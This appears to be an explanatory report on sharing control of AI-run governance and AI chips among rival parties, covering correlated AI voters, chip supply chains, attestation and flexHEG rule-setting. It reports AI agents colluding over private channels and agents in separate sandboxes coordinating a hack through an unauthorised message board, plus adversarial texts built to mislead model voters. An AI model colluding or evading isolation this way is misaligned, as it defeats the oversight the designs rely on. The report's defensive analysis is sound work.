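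The threshold should depend on which mistake is worse. In Li and Hai's tests, setting it according to how bad each kind of mistake would be reduced the expected loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Also accounting for correlated mistakes reduced it to 50.77. Most of the benefit therefore came from deciding how bad each mistake would be, which an organisation can do without measuring correlations.

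Unanimous approval may also be weaker evidence than a divided vote if the models' errors are more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. For example, the same trick might fool seven models into approving a malicious software update.

### Manipulation and collusion

Attackers can make such mistakes more common by searching for texts that mislead a particular model. An attacker who finds one can include it in the evidence and gain the vote of every organisation that uses that model. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, warns that such inputs may also work on related models. If a model is publicly available, an attacker can keep testing texts on a private copy until one works, and only the successful text will reach the register.

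Manipulation can also spread from one voter to another and affect the group's decisions. In experiments by Begin and colleagues, ten agents debating the answers to questions were right 74% of the time with one adversary in the group and 44% with nine. When the agents placed bets instead of arguing, they were right about 60% of the time with nine adversaries. Debate was more accurate than betting while most agents were honest, but less accurate once adversaries heavily outnumbered the honest agents.

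But Gao's agents needed each other's explanations to succeed, because each had only part of the evidence. The organisations could avoid this conflict by giving every model all the evidence at the start and keeping the models apart until they vote. The models couldn't correct each other's mistakes, but a compromised model couldn't talk the rest into a wrong decision.

Keeping models independent of each other may be difficult. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a team of agents a private channel, without asking them to pursue any aim of their own. Most of the 19 models tested showed some sign of collusion. Some of this behaviour was mild, such as an agent suggesting over the channel that they divide up the jobs to avoid duplicating work. When the researchers did tell agents to collude, they often planned to but then acted normally. An investigator would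 therefore need to see both the messages and the actions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a more serious, real incident, in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days in July. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) but communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Running seven voters on seven machines therefore doesn't guarantee that they will act separately. The organisations should also keep their signing keys in software that the models can't control, so that a model can recommend a vote but can't sign anything else.

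### Making the voters more independent

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones helped more, raising the effective number of voters from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But extra voters also need to be accurate. The mixed group was right 91.5% of the time on one test, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, though it did better on another test, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

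Assigning roles to copies of one model is a cheaper option. When Begin and colleagues told some copies to act as a sceptic or a subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Training models differently might also help, but the evidence that training causes the correlation is mixed. Begin and colleagues blame training that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, because it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three models with a different form of preference training, the correlation fell slightly.

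An organisation can measure how independent its voters are instead of assuming that models from different companies are independent. Ghanem proposes testing pairs of systems on cases with known flaws. If two models each miss 10% of planted frauds and their errors are independent, both should miss the same fraud in about 1% of cases. If both miss it in 5% of cases, they fail together five times as often as independent models would. The organisations could use such tests to choose the seven models, and repeat them whenever a company updates its model. But the tests can include only frauds that somebody has thought of, and an attacker will look for others.

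Fixed rules can catch some errors that all the models share. Ordinary software can check whether a complaint has a valid signature, whether the disputed order exists and whether it exceeded the agent's spending limit. Ghanem argues that checks like these restore independence for the flaws they cover. The register could also limit how many agents the models may suspend in an hour, so that one shared mistake couldn't disconnect thousands of honest agents. In a real outbreak, however, somebody would have to lift the limit quickly.

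Human voters are slower but probably more independent. By Kohli's measure, human annotators counted as four to six independent voters, compared with about two for the models. But a person who reads a model's verdict first may simply accept it, as Ghanem points out, and seven people who read the same verdict could all repeat its mistake. Human voters should therefore examine the evidence and record their own views before they see any model's recommendation. For the register, models could order a short suspension within seconds, and people at the seven organisations could then decide whether to expel the agent.

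## What power do chip designers and fabricators hold over the network?

A chip signs each of the seven organisations' votes, whether people or AI models decide how to vote. Anyone who secretly controls an organisation's chip can sign votes that the organisation never cast. If all seven use the same kind of chip, a hacker inside the company that designs or makes it might be able to forge enough votes to decide the result.

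### From design files to the data centre

Many companies handle an AI chip before anyone uses it, and some keep power over it afterwards:

1. Design. Engineers write code that describes the chip's logic, and design software turns the code into a detailed layout. A dishonest engineer could add a hidden function. So could an attacker who tampered with the software, as *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) demonstrated on a set of open-source design tools. The designer's other staff might notice, but outsiders rarely can, because most designs are secret.
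2. Licensed components. Designers buy some parts of the layout, such as memory controllers, from other companies. A supplier could hide a function in its part, and the designer has the best chance of finding it.
3. Fabrication. The fabricator prints the layout onto silicon, layer by layer. An employee with access to the files could change them first, and the designer would have to examine finished chips to notice. The fabricator can also refuse to make more chips, though existing ones keep working.
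4. Packaging and testing. As many as ten parties may have access to the chip at this stage, according to Flashbots' *ZTEE*. They could replace it with a counterfeit or, if it lacks protection, read its secret key. The designer could catch a counterfeit by checking its key, but a copied key leaves no trace.
5. Key installation. If a machine outside the chip generates the secret key, whoever runs that machine can keep a copy. Nobody could discover this by inspecting the chip.
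6. Firmware updates. The designer signs the firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls it. The designer could sign a malicious version or refuse to repair a faulty one. Owners can see that the firmware has changed, but usually not what the new version does.
7. Operation. Data-centre staff can switch the machine off or attach equipment to it. Customers would notice a shutdown but might not notice the equipment.

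The US National Security Agency sorts threats to custom chips into 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

### Few companies at each stage

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

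Many of these rivals use the same fabricator, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which dominates the most advanced manufacturing. Zeng (2026), of the market researcher IDC, names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, as sources of demand for that manufacturing. Among companies that only make other firms' designs, TSMC had a record 72.5% of sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Zeng forecasts that in 2026 TSMC will have 44% of a broader market that includes companies that make their own designs. Neither figure covers AI chips alone, and TSMC's share of those is probably higher.

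TSMC depends on ASML, the Dutch company that is the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on a chip. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Market share is a poor guide to who could take over a running network. ASML can limit how many chips the world makes, but it holds no keys to finished chips and can't stop one that is already running. A chip designer with a tenth of the market could do far more damage to a network that used only its chips, because they all accept firmware signed by the designer.

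### How a chip proves what it is

Suppose the insurer among the seven organisations runs its AI model on an Nvidia GPU, the most common type of AI chip. The other six want evidence that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) pieces together how Nvidia's remote attestation provides this:

1. During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique secret key, fused into the hardware. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key.
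2. When the GPU starts, code that nobody can change checks the signature on the firmware. The GPU then combines its secret with fingerprints of the firmware to make a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key.
3. The verifier, a program that checks the GPU, collects a chain of five certificates. They link the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so an attacker can't substitute a false one.
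4. The verifier asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The GPU signs a report with the attestation key. The report contains up to 64 measurements, which are fingerprints of its firmware and settings, and a fresh random number from the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old report.
6. The verifier downloads the correct measurements from another Nvidia service, checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares them with the report.

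All six steps depend on Nvidia. Someone who stole its root key could certify keys that belong to no chip, letting ordinary software pose as a protected GPU. A thief with the firmware-signing key could make genuine GPUs accept malicious firmware. The comparison in step 6 should detect the malicious firmware, unless the firmware can falsify its own measurements or the thief can also sign false reference values.

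Nvidia can also make an uncompromised GPU fail the attestation check, by revoking its certificate or by not answering verification requests. This gives a designer a faster way to refuse service than a fabricator has. A network that requires fresh attestation every hour could lose all its Nvidia machines within an hour of an outage in Nvidia's verification service, even though every chip still worked.

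Using a verifier run by another company doesn't necessarily remove the dependence on Nvidia. Intel offers one, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, and Intel (2026) warns customers that it issues no confirmation if that service is unavailable. Intel can instead check the evidence itself with a local copy of the verification software, but it still needs Nvidia's reference measurements and revocation data. Protected GPUs also rely on a protected main processor, such as Intel's, so a serious failure at either company can undermine the result.

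An attestation report can be correct and still leave things out. On Nvidia's recent Blackwell systems, the data centre's operator manages the network that connects the GPUs, and several customers can share it. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can check the GPUs but can't yet use attestation to check the operator's network software or its settings. More generally, attestation can show that a chip runs the approved firmware, but that firmware may have flaws.

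### Seven members and one line of chips

If all seven organisations use the same line of chips, a 1% chance that those chips have a hidden flaw that gives an attacker control raises the risk of a forged decision from about 0.0006% to about 1%. Adding organisations wouldn't help if they used the same chips too.

Buying from several designers helps, but the number of designers matters. In the table, each line of chips has its own 1% chance of a hidden flaw, and each organisation still has its separate 5% risk.

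| Lines of chips | Organisations using each line | Chance that attackers can force a decision | Chance that they can block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Two | 4 and 3 | 0.17% | 2.4% |
| Four | 2, 2, 2 and 1 | 0.009% | 1.1% |
| Seven | 1 each | 0.0014% | 0.61% |

Moving from one line to two makes forgery about six times less likely but blocking more likely. With two lines, a flaw in either would compromise at least three organisations, enough to block a decision. With four lines, as with four separate programs, no single flaw would compromise more than two organisations.

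These figures hold only if flaws in different lines are unrelated. If TSMC makes all four, and there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker inside TSMC could compromise them all, the chance of forgery is at least 0.1%, more than ten times the figure in the table. The four designs might also share a licensed component or design software. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these risks, so a buyer should find out what its suppliers have in common before it counts them as separate.

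### Attacks that researchers have demonstrated

The best-documented attacks on attestation need physical access to a server. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a 2025 attack in which researchers used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000 to extract an attestation key from an Intel server.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to newer servers. They observed the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory, and extracted the key that an up-to-date Intel machine uses for attestation. That key let them sign false reports for unprotected machines. They also presented a report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own, so AI programs appeared to run under protection when they didn't. Their equipment also cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

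This is a serious problem for shared control because attestation is supposed to let members check machines they don't own, and a machine's owner always has physical access to it. In an open network that admits anyone with a valid report, an attacker with one extracted key might enrol thousands of imaginary machines, unless the network allows each chip only one identity.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says that Intel's protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the weakness with an update, because it lies in the hardware that encrypts memory. They describe two partial remedies that some networks are adopting, which are to check that a machine is in a secure data centre and to accept only listed processors known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly proposes that an organisation endorse a machine as well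 as the chip's own report being checked. These remedies make forgery harder but shift trust from the chip to whoever runs the building. If that is usually one of five cloud companies, the network may have replaced one concentrated risk with another.

Attackers don't always need physical access or a stolen key. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk records that in February 2025 Google found a weakness in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the instructions that control a processor's basic operations. The weakness let an attacker load malicious microcode that AMD had never signed. AMD could correct it with updates, unlike the weakness in memory encryption.

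### Hidden changes to the chip itself

Tampering with hardware on its way to a buyer is a real danger. In 2024 Israel killed and injured members of Hezbollah with explosives hidden in pagers. But nobody has publicly documented a fabricator secretly altering an AI chip. Researchers have shown only that parts of such an attack are feasible and that it could be very hard to detect.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied an attack that one person with access to a chip's layout files might carry out. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation. The attacker replaces a few cells with others of the same size that do the opposite, such as giving a 1 where the original gave a 0. The fabricator then makes the chip as usual.

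An inspector might look for the swap by grinding the chip down from the back and photographing it with an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues compared such images from four generations of manufacturing, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every generation they found pairs of cells that did different things but looked the same, and the problem was worst at 28 nanometres. They used such pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core, that would give an ordinary program privileges it shouldn't have.

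Better microscopes might distinguish some of these pairs, and electrical tests might reveal some changes, although Dorschel and colleagues expect that to be difficult. They also suggest that designers find out in advance which cells look alike and avoid using them, which has little effect on the chip's size or speed. This works only against swapped cells, and a fully dishonest fabricator could change the silicon in other ways. The study also covered only processes far less advanced than the 3- and 5-nanometre ones TSMC uses to make AI chips.

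Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor triggered by a signal. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second could need 585 years to find it. Flashbots estimates that recognising such a number takes more than 400 transistors, which is a lot for a hidden change but a tiny fraction of the around 200 billion in a large AI chip.

### Open designs

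OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra for use inside larger chips. Because the designs are public, outsiders can examine them for mistakes and backdoors.

They still can't confirm that a finished chip matches the published design. Flashbots notes that OpenTitan's final layout is secret because it reveals details of the fabricator's process. Some fabricators let designers publish complete layouts, but only for old processes such as SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. By Flashbots' estimate, a chip made that way can cost 20 times as much as the same chip at 28 nanometres and be five to ten times slower or less efficient. Nobody could build a competitive AI chip with those drawbacks. OpenTitan also uses Ibex, the core the backdoor was made for,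 and its openness would not prevent someone from making an altered copy.

A popular open design could also become a shared weakness. If every designer adopted Caliptra, buying from four of them would give no protection against a flaw in Caliptra itself. Wider scrutiny makes such a flaw less likely, but wide adoption would make its effects larger.

Open chip designs are more practical for holding the seven organisations' signing keys than for running their AI models. Signing a vote takes very little computing power, so each organisation could keep its key in a small, old-fashioned chip that inspectors can examine thoroughly. The AI model could run on an Nvidia GPU and recommend a vote, and a person could approve it on the small chip. A flaw in the GPU could then produce bad advice in all seven organisations at once, but couldn't sign anything. The small chips would need to come from at least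 four makers. They would also need to display each decision clearly, or the organisations could repeat Bybit's mistake of approving something they couldn't read.

Openness doesn't solve the problem of copied keys either, but a chip can generate its own key from electrical noise or from tiny, uncontrollable differences between chips. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) favours using these differences because the chip can recreate the key each time it starts and never has to store it. The fabricator can't predict the key or make a second chip with the same one. Bellemare acknowledges that the method needs more study, and buyers would still have to check that the chip contains the intended key generator.

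### Independent inspection

The most thorough inspections destroy the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Sampling works well against widespread tampering but badly against a targeted attack. If an attacker alters seven chips in a batch of 10,000 and steers them to the seven organisations, inspecting 300 chips at random has only a 19% chance of including any of the altered chips.

Flashbots would close this gap by assigning chips to buyers at random, as well as choosing the inspectors at random. If each organisation needs one chip, the chance that any organisation receives one of the seven altered chips falls to about 0.5%. To have a good chance of controlling five organisations, the attacker would have to alter thousands of chips, and the sample would almost certainly include many of them.

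The inspectors must also know what a correct chip looks like. If every chip in the batch has the same backdoor, comparing the chips won't reveal it. Flashbots suggests showing the secret layout to a committee, whose members would confirm that an image of a chip matches both the layout and the published part of the design. One honest member could be enough to expose a false match. But the fabricator would probably choose the committee, and the fabricator may not want anyone to photograph its chips.

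Another approach is to check every chip quickly and a few in depth. Basic electrical tests are cheap but provide almost no protection against a skilled attacker, and X-raying chips or taking them apart is too slow to do for every chip. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes an intermediate step in which automated equipment would measure each device's power use and people would examine any unusual devices more closely.

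*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, reviews techniques for each stage from chip design to manufacture and finds that none gives enough protection alone. It recommends combining several and spending the most effort on chips whose compromise would do the most harm. It also recommends neutral inspectors and ways to share evidence without exposing trade secrets. For the register, this would mean inspecting the signing chips more strictly than the chips in a furniture maker's office. Governments could require more intrusive checks by treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one such check, which is to lock factory equipment to an approved design.

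### Voters, vouchers or inspected suppliers

If Nvidia joined the seven organisations and three of the others used its chips for signing, a hacker inside Nvidia might control four votes. Chip companies know more about their products than anyone else, but the group can get that expertise without giving them votes, by requiring designers to report flaws promptly and explain them to the voters.

It is harder to avoid relying on designers to vouch for a chip's identity, because only the designer, or a company it has authorised, can confirm which keys belong to its genuine chips. The register should therefore require the designer's certificate for a new machine, but the certificate should never be enough to admit it. Five organisations would still have to approve the machine and record its key, owner and location. A thief with the designer's root key could then certify any number of fake chips,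 but the key alone would not get any of them admitted.

The designer can still block new machines by refusing to certify them, but it shouldn't have the same power over machines already in the network. If the designer revokes a chip's certificate, the register could treat this as evidence. Any three organisations could then suspend the machine, but expelling it would take five. The organisations could also keep signed copies of the reference measurements, so that an outage at the designer wouldn't immediately disconnect everyone. These copies would need to expire, perhaps after a few days, because firmware with a known flaw might still match old ones. During an attack on the chips, this arrangement would be slower than letting the designer disconnect them all at once.

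Fabricators don't need a vote or a role in confirming identity, as long as each chip generates its own key. They should be suppliers whose work others inspect. The seven organisations probably can't demand inspections by themselves, because they buy only a few servers and matter little to TSMC. Nvidia, the large cloud companies and governments have much more influence, so smaller networks may have to rely on inspections that those buyers arrange.

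## Can control of AI chips be shared among rival parties?

Politicians in Washington want to control where AI chips go after they leave the United States. China's regulator has objected to the idea that an American company could track or switch off chips in Chinese data centres. Some researchers therefore propose chips that would enforce only rules jointly approved by rival governments.

### Tracking and licensing by one party

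A location check uses a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Suppose the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes four milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 400 km away and can't be in China.

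The owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the check can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. A slow network can make an honest owner's chip fail the check. A thief who extracted the chip's key, as Chuang and colleagues did with an Intel machine, could have a computer near the server answer in its place. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

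A chip with a licence to run works only until a signed permission expires, so the issuer can stop the chip by not renewing the permission. This gives the issuer more power than a location check does. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that new firmware might be able to add such licences to existing chips.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced American AI chips sent abroad, or to monitor the inventory, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version didn't force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, although a House committee described location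 verification as a key provision, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was required agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had not endorsed the three bills. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce* describes a potential showdown with the president.

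The case for tracking is that smuggling is widespread and officials can't inspect every data centre. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Typically, a shell company in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. A location check could expose this if the chips stopped responding or responded too slowly. It wouldn't reveal a Chinese company using chips in Malaysia over the internet, which is why the United States introduced separate rules on remote access in November.

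### The objections to remote disabling

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off switch would help hackers, because anyone who gained control of it could disable the scanners, traffic systems and laboratories that use the company's chips. Its main example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device that gave the American government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it that let people tamper with the system. NVIDIA accepts monitoring software that customers know about and agree to, but not controls they can't remove.

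This is a good argument against giving one party an off switch, but leaving out the switch doesn't remove the danger, because a designer's firmware-signing key already gives much the same power to whoever holds or steals it. The argument is also weaker against location checks, which don't shut chips off. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now plans to require it. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

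Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a central system. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that open-source software on the customer's servers collects data, without changing anything, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers can read the software's code, but they have to let Nvidia, an American company, receive the data. Nvidia has not said when foreign AI cloud providers will have to start using the system.

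China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the H20, a chip designed for sale in China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and that Nvidia denied having such access. The regulator's concern was based partly on American statements. China Daily (2025) reports that it cited American experts who considered the technology mature, and the article also mentions American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Whether or not the H20 has a hidden switch, better engineering alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because Beijing objects to who would control the switch as well as to how secure it is.

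### A processor that checks the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would put the rules on the chip and require several parties to approve them. ARIA commissioned reports on the idea from James Petrie and Onni Aarne. Their design adds a guarantee processor, which checks what the AI chip runs, and a secure enclosure, which protects the chip and the processor from tampering. In the most robust version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the checks do not depend on the AI chip's own reports of its work.

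Suppose the rules require safety tests for any model above a certain size:

1. A developer starts to train a model on several thousand chips. Their guarantee processors identify one another and exchange encrypted messages.
2. Each processor counts the operations on its own chip, and together they work out the total.
3. When the total reaches the limit, the processors check for signed results from the required tests.
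4. If the results are missing, the processors either record the violation or stop the training, depending on what the parties have agreed.
5. The developer can show other governments a signed statement that the work met the rules, without revealing the model.
6. If somebody cuts into the enclosure, its sensors trigger a mechanism that permanently disables the chip.

The last step is essential only if the chip enforces rules. If the agreement only involves checking compliance, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that an inspector would notice signs of tampering on the enclosure.

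Such rules work best for things a processor can measure. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie point out that a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them. The hardware could limit the size of the models anyone trains, but it couldn't reliably stop criminals from using a permitted model.

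### Dalrymple's requirements

Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk about the idea, listed what such hardware must do to deserve the name. The main requirements divide power between the chip's owner and whoever makes the rules:

- No covert surveillance. The hardware must never help an authority secretly read or alter the owner's data, whatever firmware it later receives.
- No need to send data out. The checks must work on a machine that can receive data but physically can't transmit any. Satellites could broadcast signed signals that let the chip work out where it is.
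- Enforceable limits. The authority can block some computations even if the owner resists with a foreign government's help. Breaking open the chip must leave it useless.
- Disclosed rules. The hardware may block work only under rules that the authority has made public, apart from details such as the contents of a security test.
- Rules that can change. Authorised parties can issue new rules as often as every ten minutes, and a quorum can change the quorum itself.
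- Irreversible limits. The parties can permanently give up the power to make certain kinds of rules.

The ban on transmitting data would answer part of China's objection, since a Chinese data centre could obey the rules without reporting to anyone abroad. But other governments would then learn about its compliance only if it chose to send them a statement. The disclosure requirement would prevent a secret off switch, but a public rule could still let somebody stop a particular country's chips. Whether such a rule could be adopted depends on who must approve it.

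If a quorum could change its own membership, one government could start the system alone and share control later without replacing any chips. Until it shared control, that government would be a central authority. Changing the quorum also needs a high threshold. If any five of seven parties could do it, they could remove the other two and then write whatever rules they liked.

Dalrymple suggests some unusual rules that rivals might want. One would keep a powerful new model locked until every party to the agreement had access to it, so whoever built it first wouldn't gain a lead. Another would cap advanced agents at 50,000 worldwide and let people trade permits to run them.

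### Unanimity or a supermajority

Aarne and Petrie propose a simple starting point for approving rules. Every guarantee processor would hold the public keys of a small set of approvers, each a major state or group of states. A processor would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

The alternative is to require a supermajority, perhaps five votes out of seven, to pass a rule. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist this, because the others could combine against them. Five parties might approve a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by another party, or try to force a leading developer to share its technology. A state is safe from this only if it can block a rule alone, which would take three of the seven votes.

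A veto protects a state from rules aimed against it, but it also lets the party least worried about a danger block restrictions on it. Suppose new evidence shows that a kind of training is dangerous, and each party independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to restrict it. Three parties would all agree 51% of the time, and seven would all agree only 21% of the time. If five votes out of seven were enough, the restriction would pass 85% of the time.

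A veto is most dangerous when one party has found a flaw in the guarantee processors. That party could use the flaw to escape the rules on its own chips and then refuse to sign the repair, while the others remained bound. Requiring fewer parties to approve security repairs would help, but a repair could hide a change to the rules. Every party would therefore need time to read the code before its chips accepted the repair.

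### How expiry turns silence into power

New rules don't help if owners can keep using the old ones. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have each set of rules expire after a limited time, such as three months, measured by a clock in the chip. The chip would then lock unless its owner had installed a newer set.

As with short-lived credentials for agents, a party whose refusal to sign would eventually lock every chip can demand concessions in return for its signature. Normally its own chips would lock too, so carrying out the threat would also hurt the party itself. The threat is more believable from a party that has few AI chips or has secretly found a way to keep its own running.

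Aarne and Petrie would require fewer approvals to extend the current rules, so that failed talks don't cause a shutdown. The table shows the choices for three rival blocs, and also applies to an operating licence they issue jointly.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can keep the old rules in force | Who can lock the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any one bloc | Only all three together |
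| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Only all three together | Any one bloc |

If one signature is enough, a bloc could publicly agree to stricter rules but secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres, because the chips there would have no record of the newer rules. If all three must sign, any bloc can shut down the world's AI chips by refusing. Buterin's idea of chips that run only while several international bodies keep signing would also give each body this power if every body must sign. If two signatures are required, two blocs can put pressure on the third, but no bloc can shut the system down or extend old rules by itself. That seems the least bad choice for three blocs of similar strength.

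Other measures could make secret extensions harder. Chips could attest which rules they were running, though a government might avoid this for some of its chips by claiming they had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs. This would prevent the processor from approving two sets of rules for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

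Some people might want every party to have an off switch for AI development, because they think nobody should take its risks without everyone's consent. Aarne and Petrie think such a switch would be more acceptable if it applied only to chips used for research. A diplomatic quarrel could then stop the training of new models without stopping hospitals from using existing ones.

### Rights that no vote can remove

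Expiry would be less drastic if a chip whose rules had expired fell back on a permanent baseline ruleset instead of locking. Under that baseline, small groups of chips with slow connections to the outside could still run anything, and models that the approvers had once accepted as safe could stay available forever. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. They expect it to be very hard to build into early versions, and doubt that a major state would accept being limited to it for long.

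The parties could also agree on limits to future rules. The easiest limit to build is a ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. Designers could create one by letting owners decline updates, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect owners from abusive rules, but nobody could force them to install a repair or obey a restriction prompted by new evidence. A ratchet therefore makes sense mainly if the first rules are very strict, for instance if governments respond to an accident by banning all large training runs until a particular kind is shown to be safe.

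More ambitious limits are difficult to express in code. Two governments might easily agree that no rule should put either at a disadvantage, but a processor can't determine whether a limit on one type of chip does that. A mistake in an irreversible limit would last as long as the chips did.

### Two blocs, two processors

A bloc could bypass even perfect voting rules by hiding a backdoor in the processor that enforces them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the processor together and make each other justify every choice. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each bloc could design and make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every AI chip would carry both processors and lock if their outputs didn't match. If an American backdoor approved forbidden work, the Chinese processor would still reject it, and vice versa. Other countries could trust the chip if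 they believed the two blocs wouldn't conspire.

But a mismatch locks the chip, so either bloc could disable it by making its own processor give a wrong answer. If attackers had an independent 5% chance of controlling each processor, their chance of being able to get forbidden work approved would fall to 0.25%, but their chance of being able to lock the chip would rise to nearly 10%. Requiring the outputs to match also wouldn't stop one of the processors from leaking data. Preventing that would take physical limits on what the chip can transmit, as Dalrymple wants.

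Both blocs must also trust whatever compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie propose protecting it with two nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be as hard to open as possible. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each bloc make its rival's guarantee processors, because one bloc could plant a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips.

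### Watching the factory

A factory could still make processors that differ from the approved design. Besides locking its equipment to that design, Aarne and Petrie would have an international body, the member states or both oversee production:

1. Each major bloc keeps at least one inspector at the factory at all times, and cameras record the work.
2. Somebody other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor automatically.
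3. A random draw decides which testing centre receives each processor, so an attacker can't send altered ones to a centre it controls.
4. Processors and finished devices travel in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.
5. Inspectors choose about one finished device in 1,000 for much deeper tests. They try to make it misbehave, check that tampering disables it, and photograph some of the chips in detail.
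6. Another random draw assigns the remaining devices to buyers.

An attacker would have to get past several of these checks at once. Intelligence agencies could also take part in authorised attempts to defeat the checks, with rewards for success.

If an attacker has altered *n* chips and inspectors choose a random share *p* of all chips for the deeper tests, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is:

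1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Altered chips | One in 1,000 tested | One in 1,000 tested, but tests miss half of altered chips | One in 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

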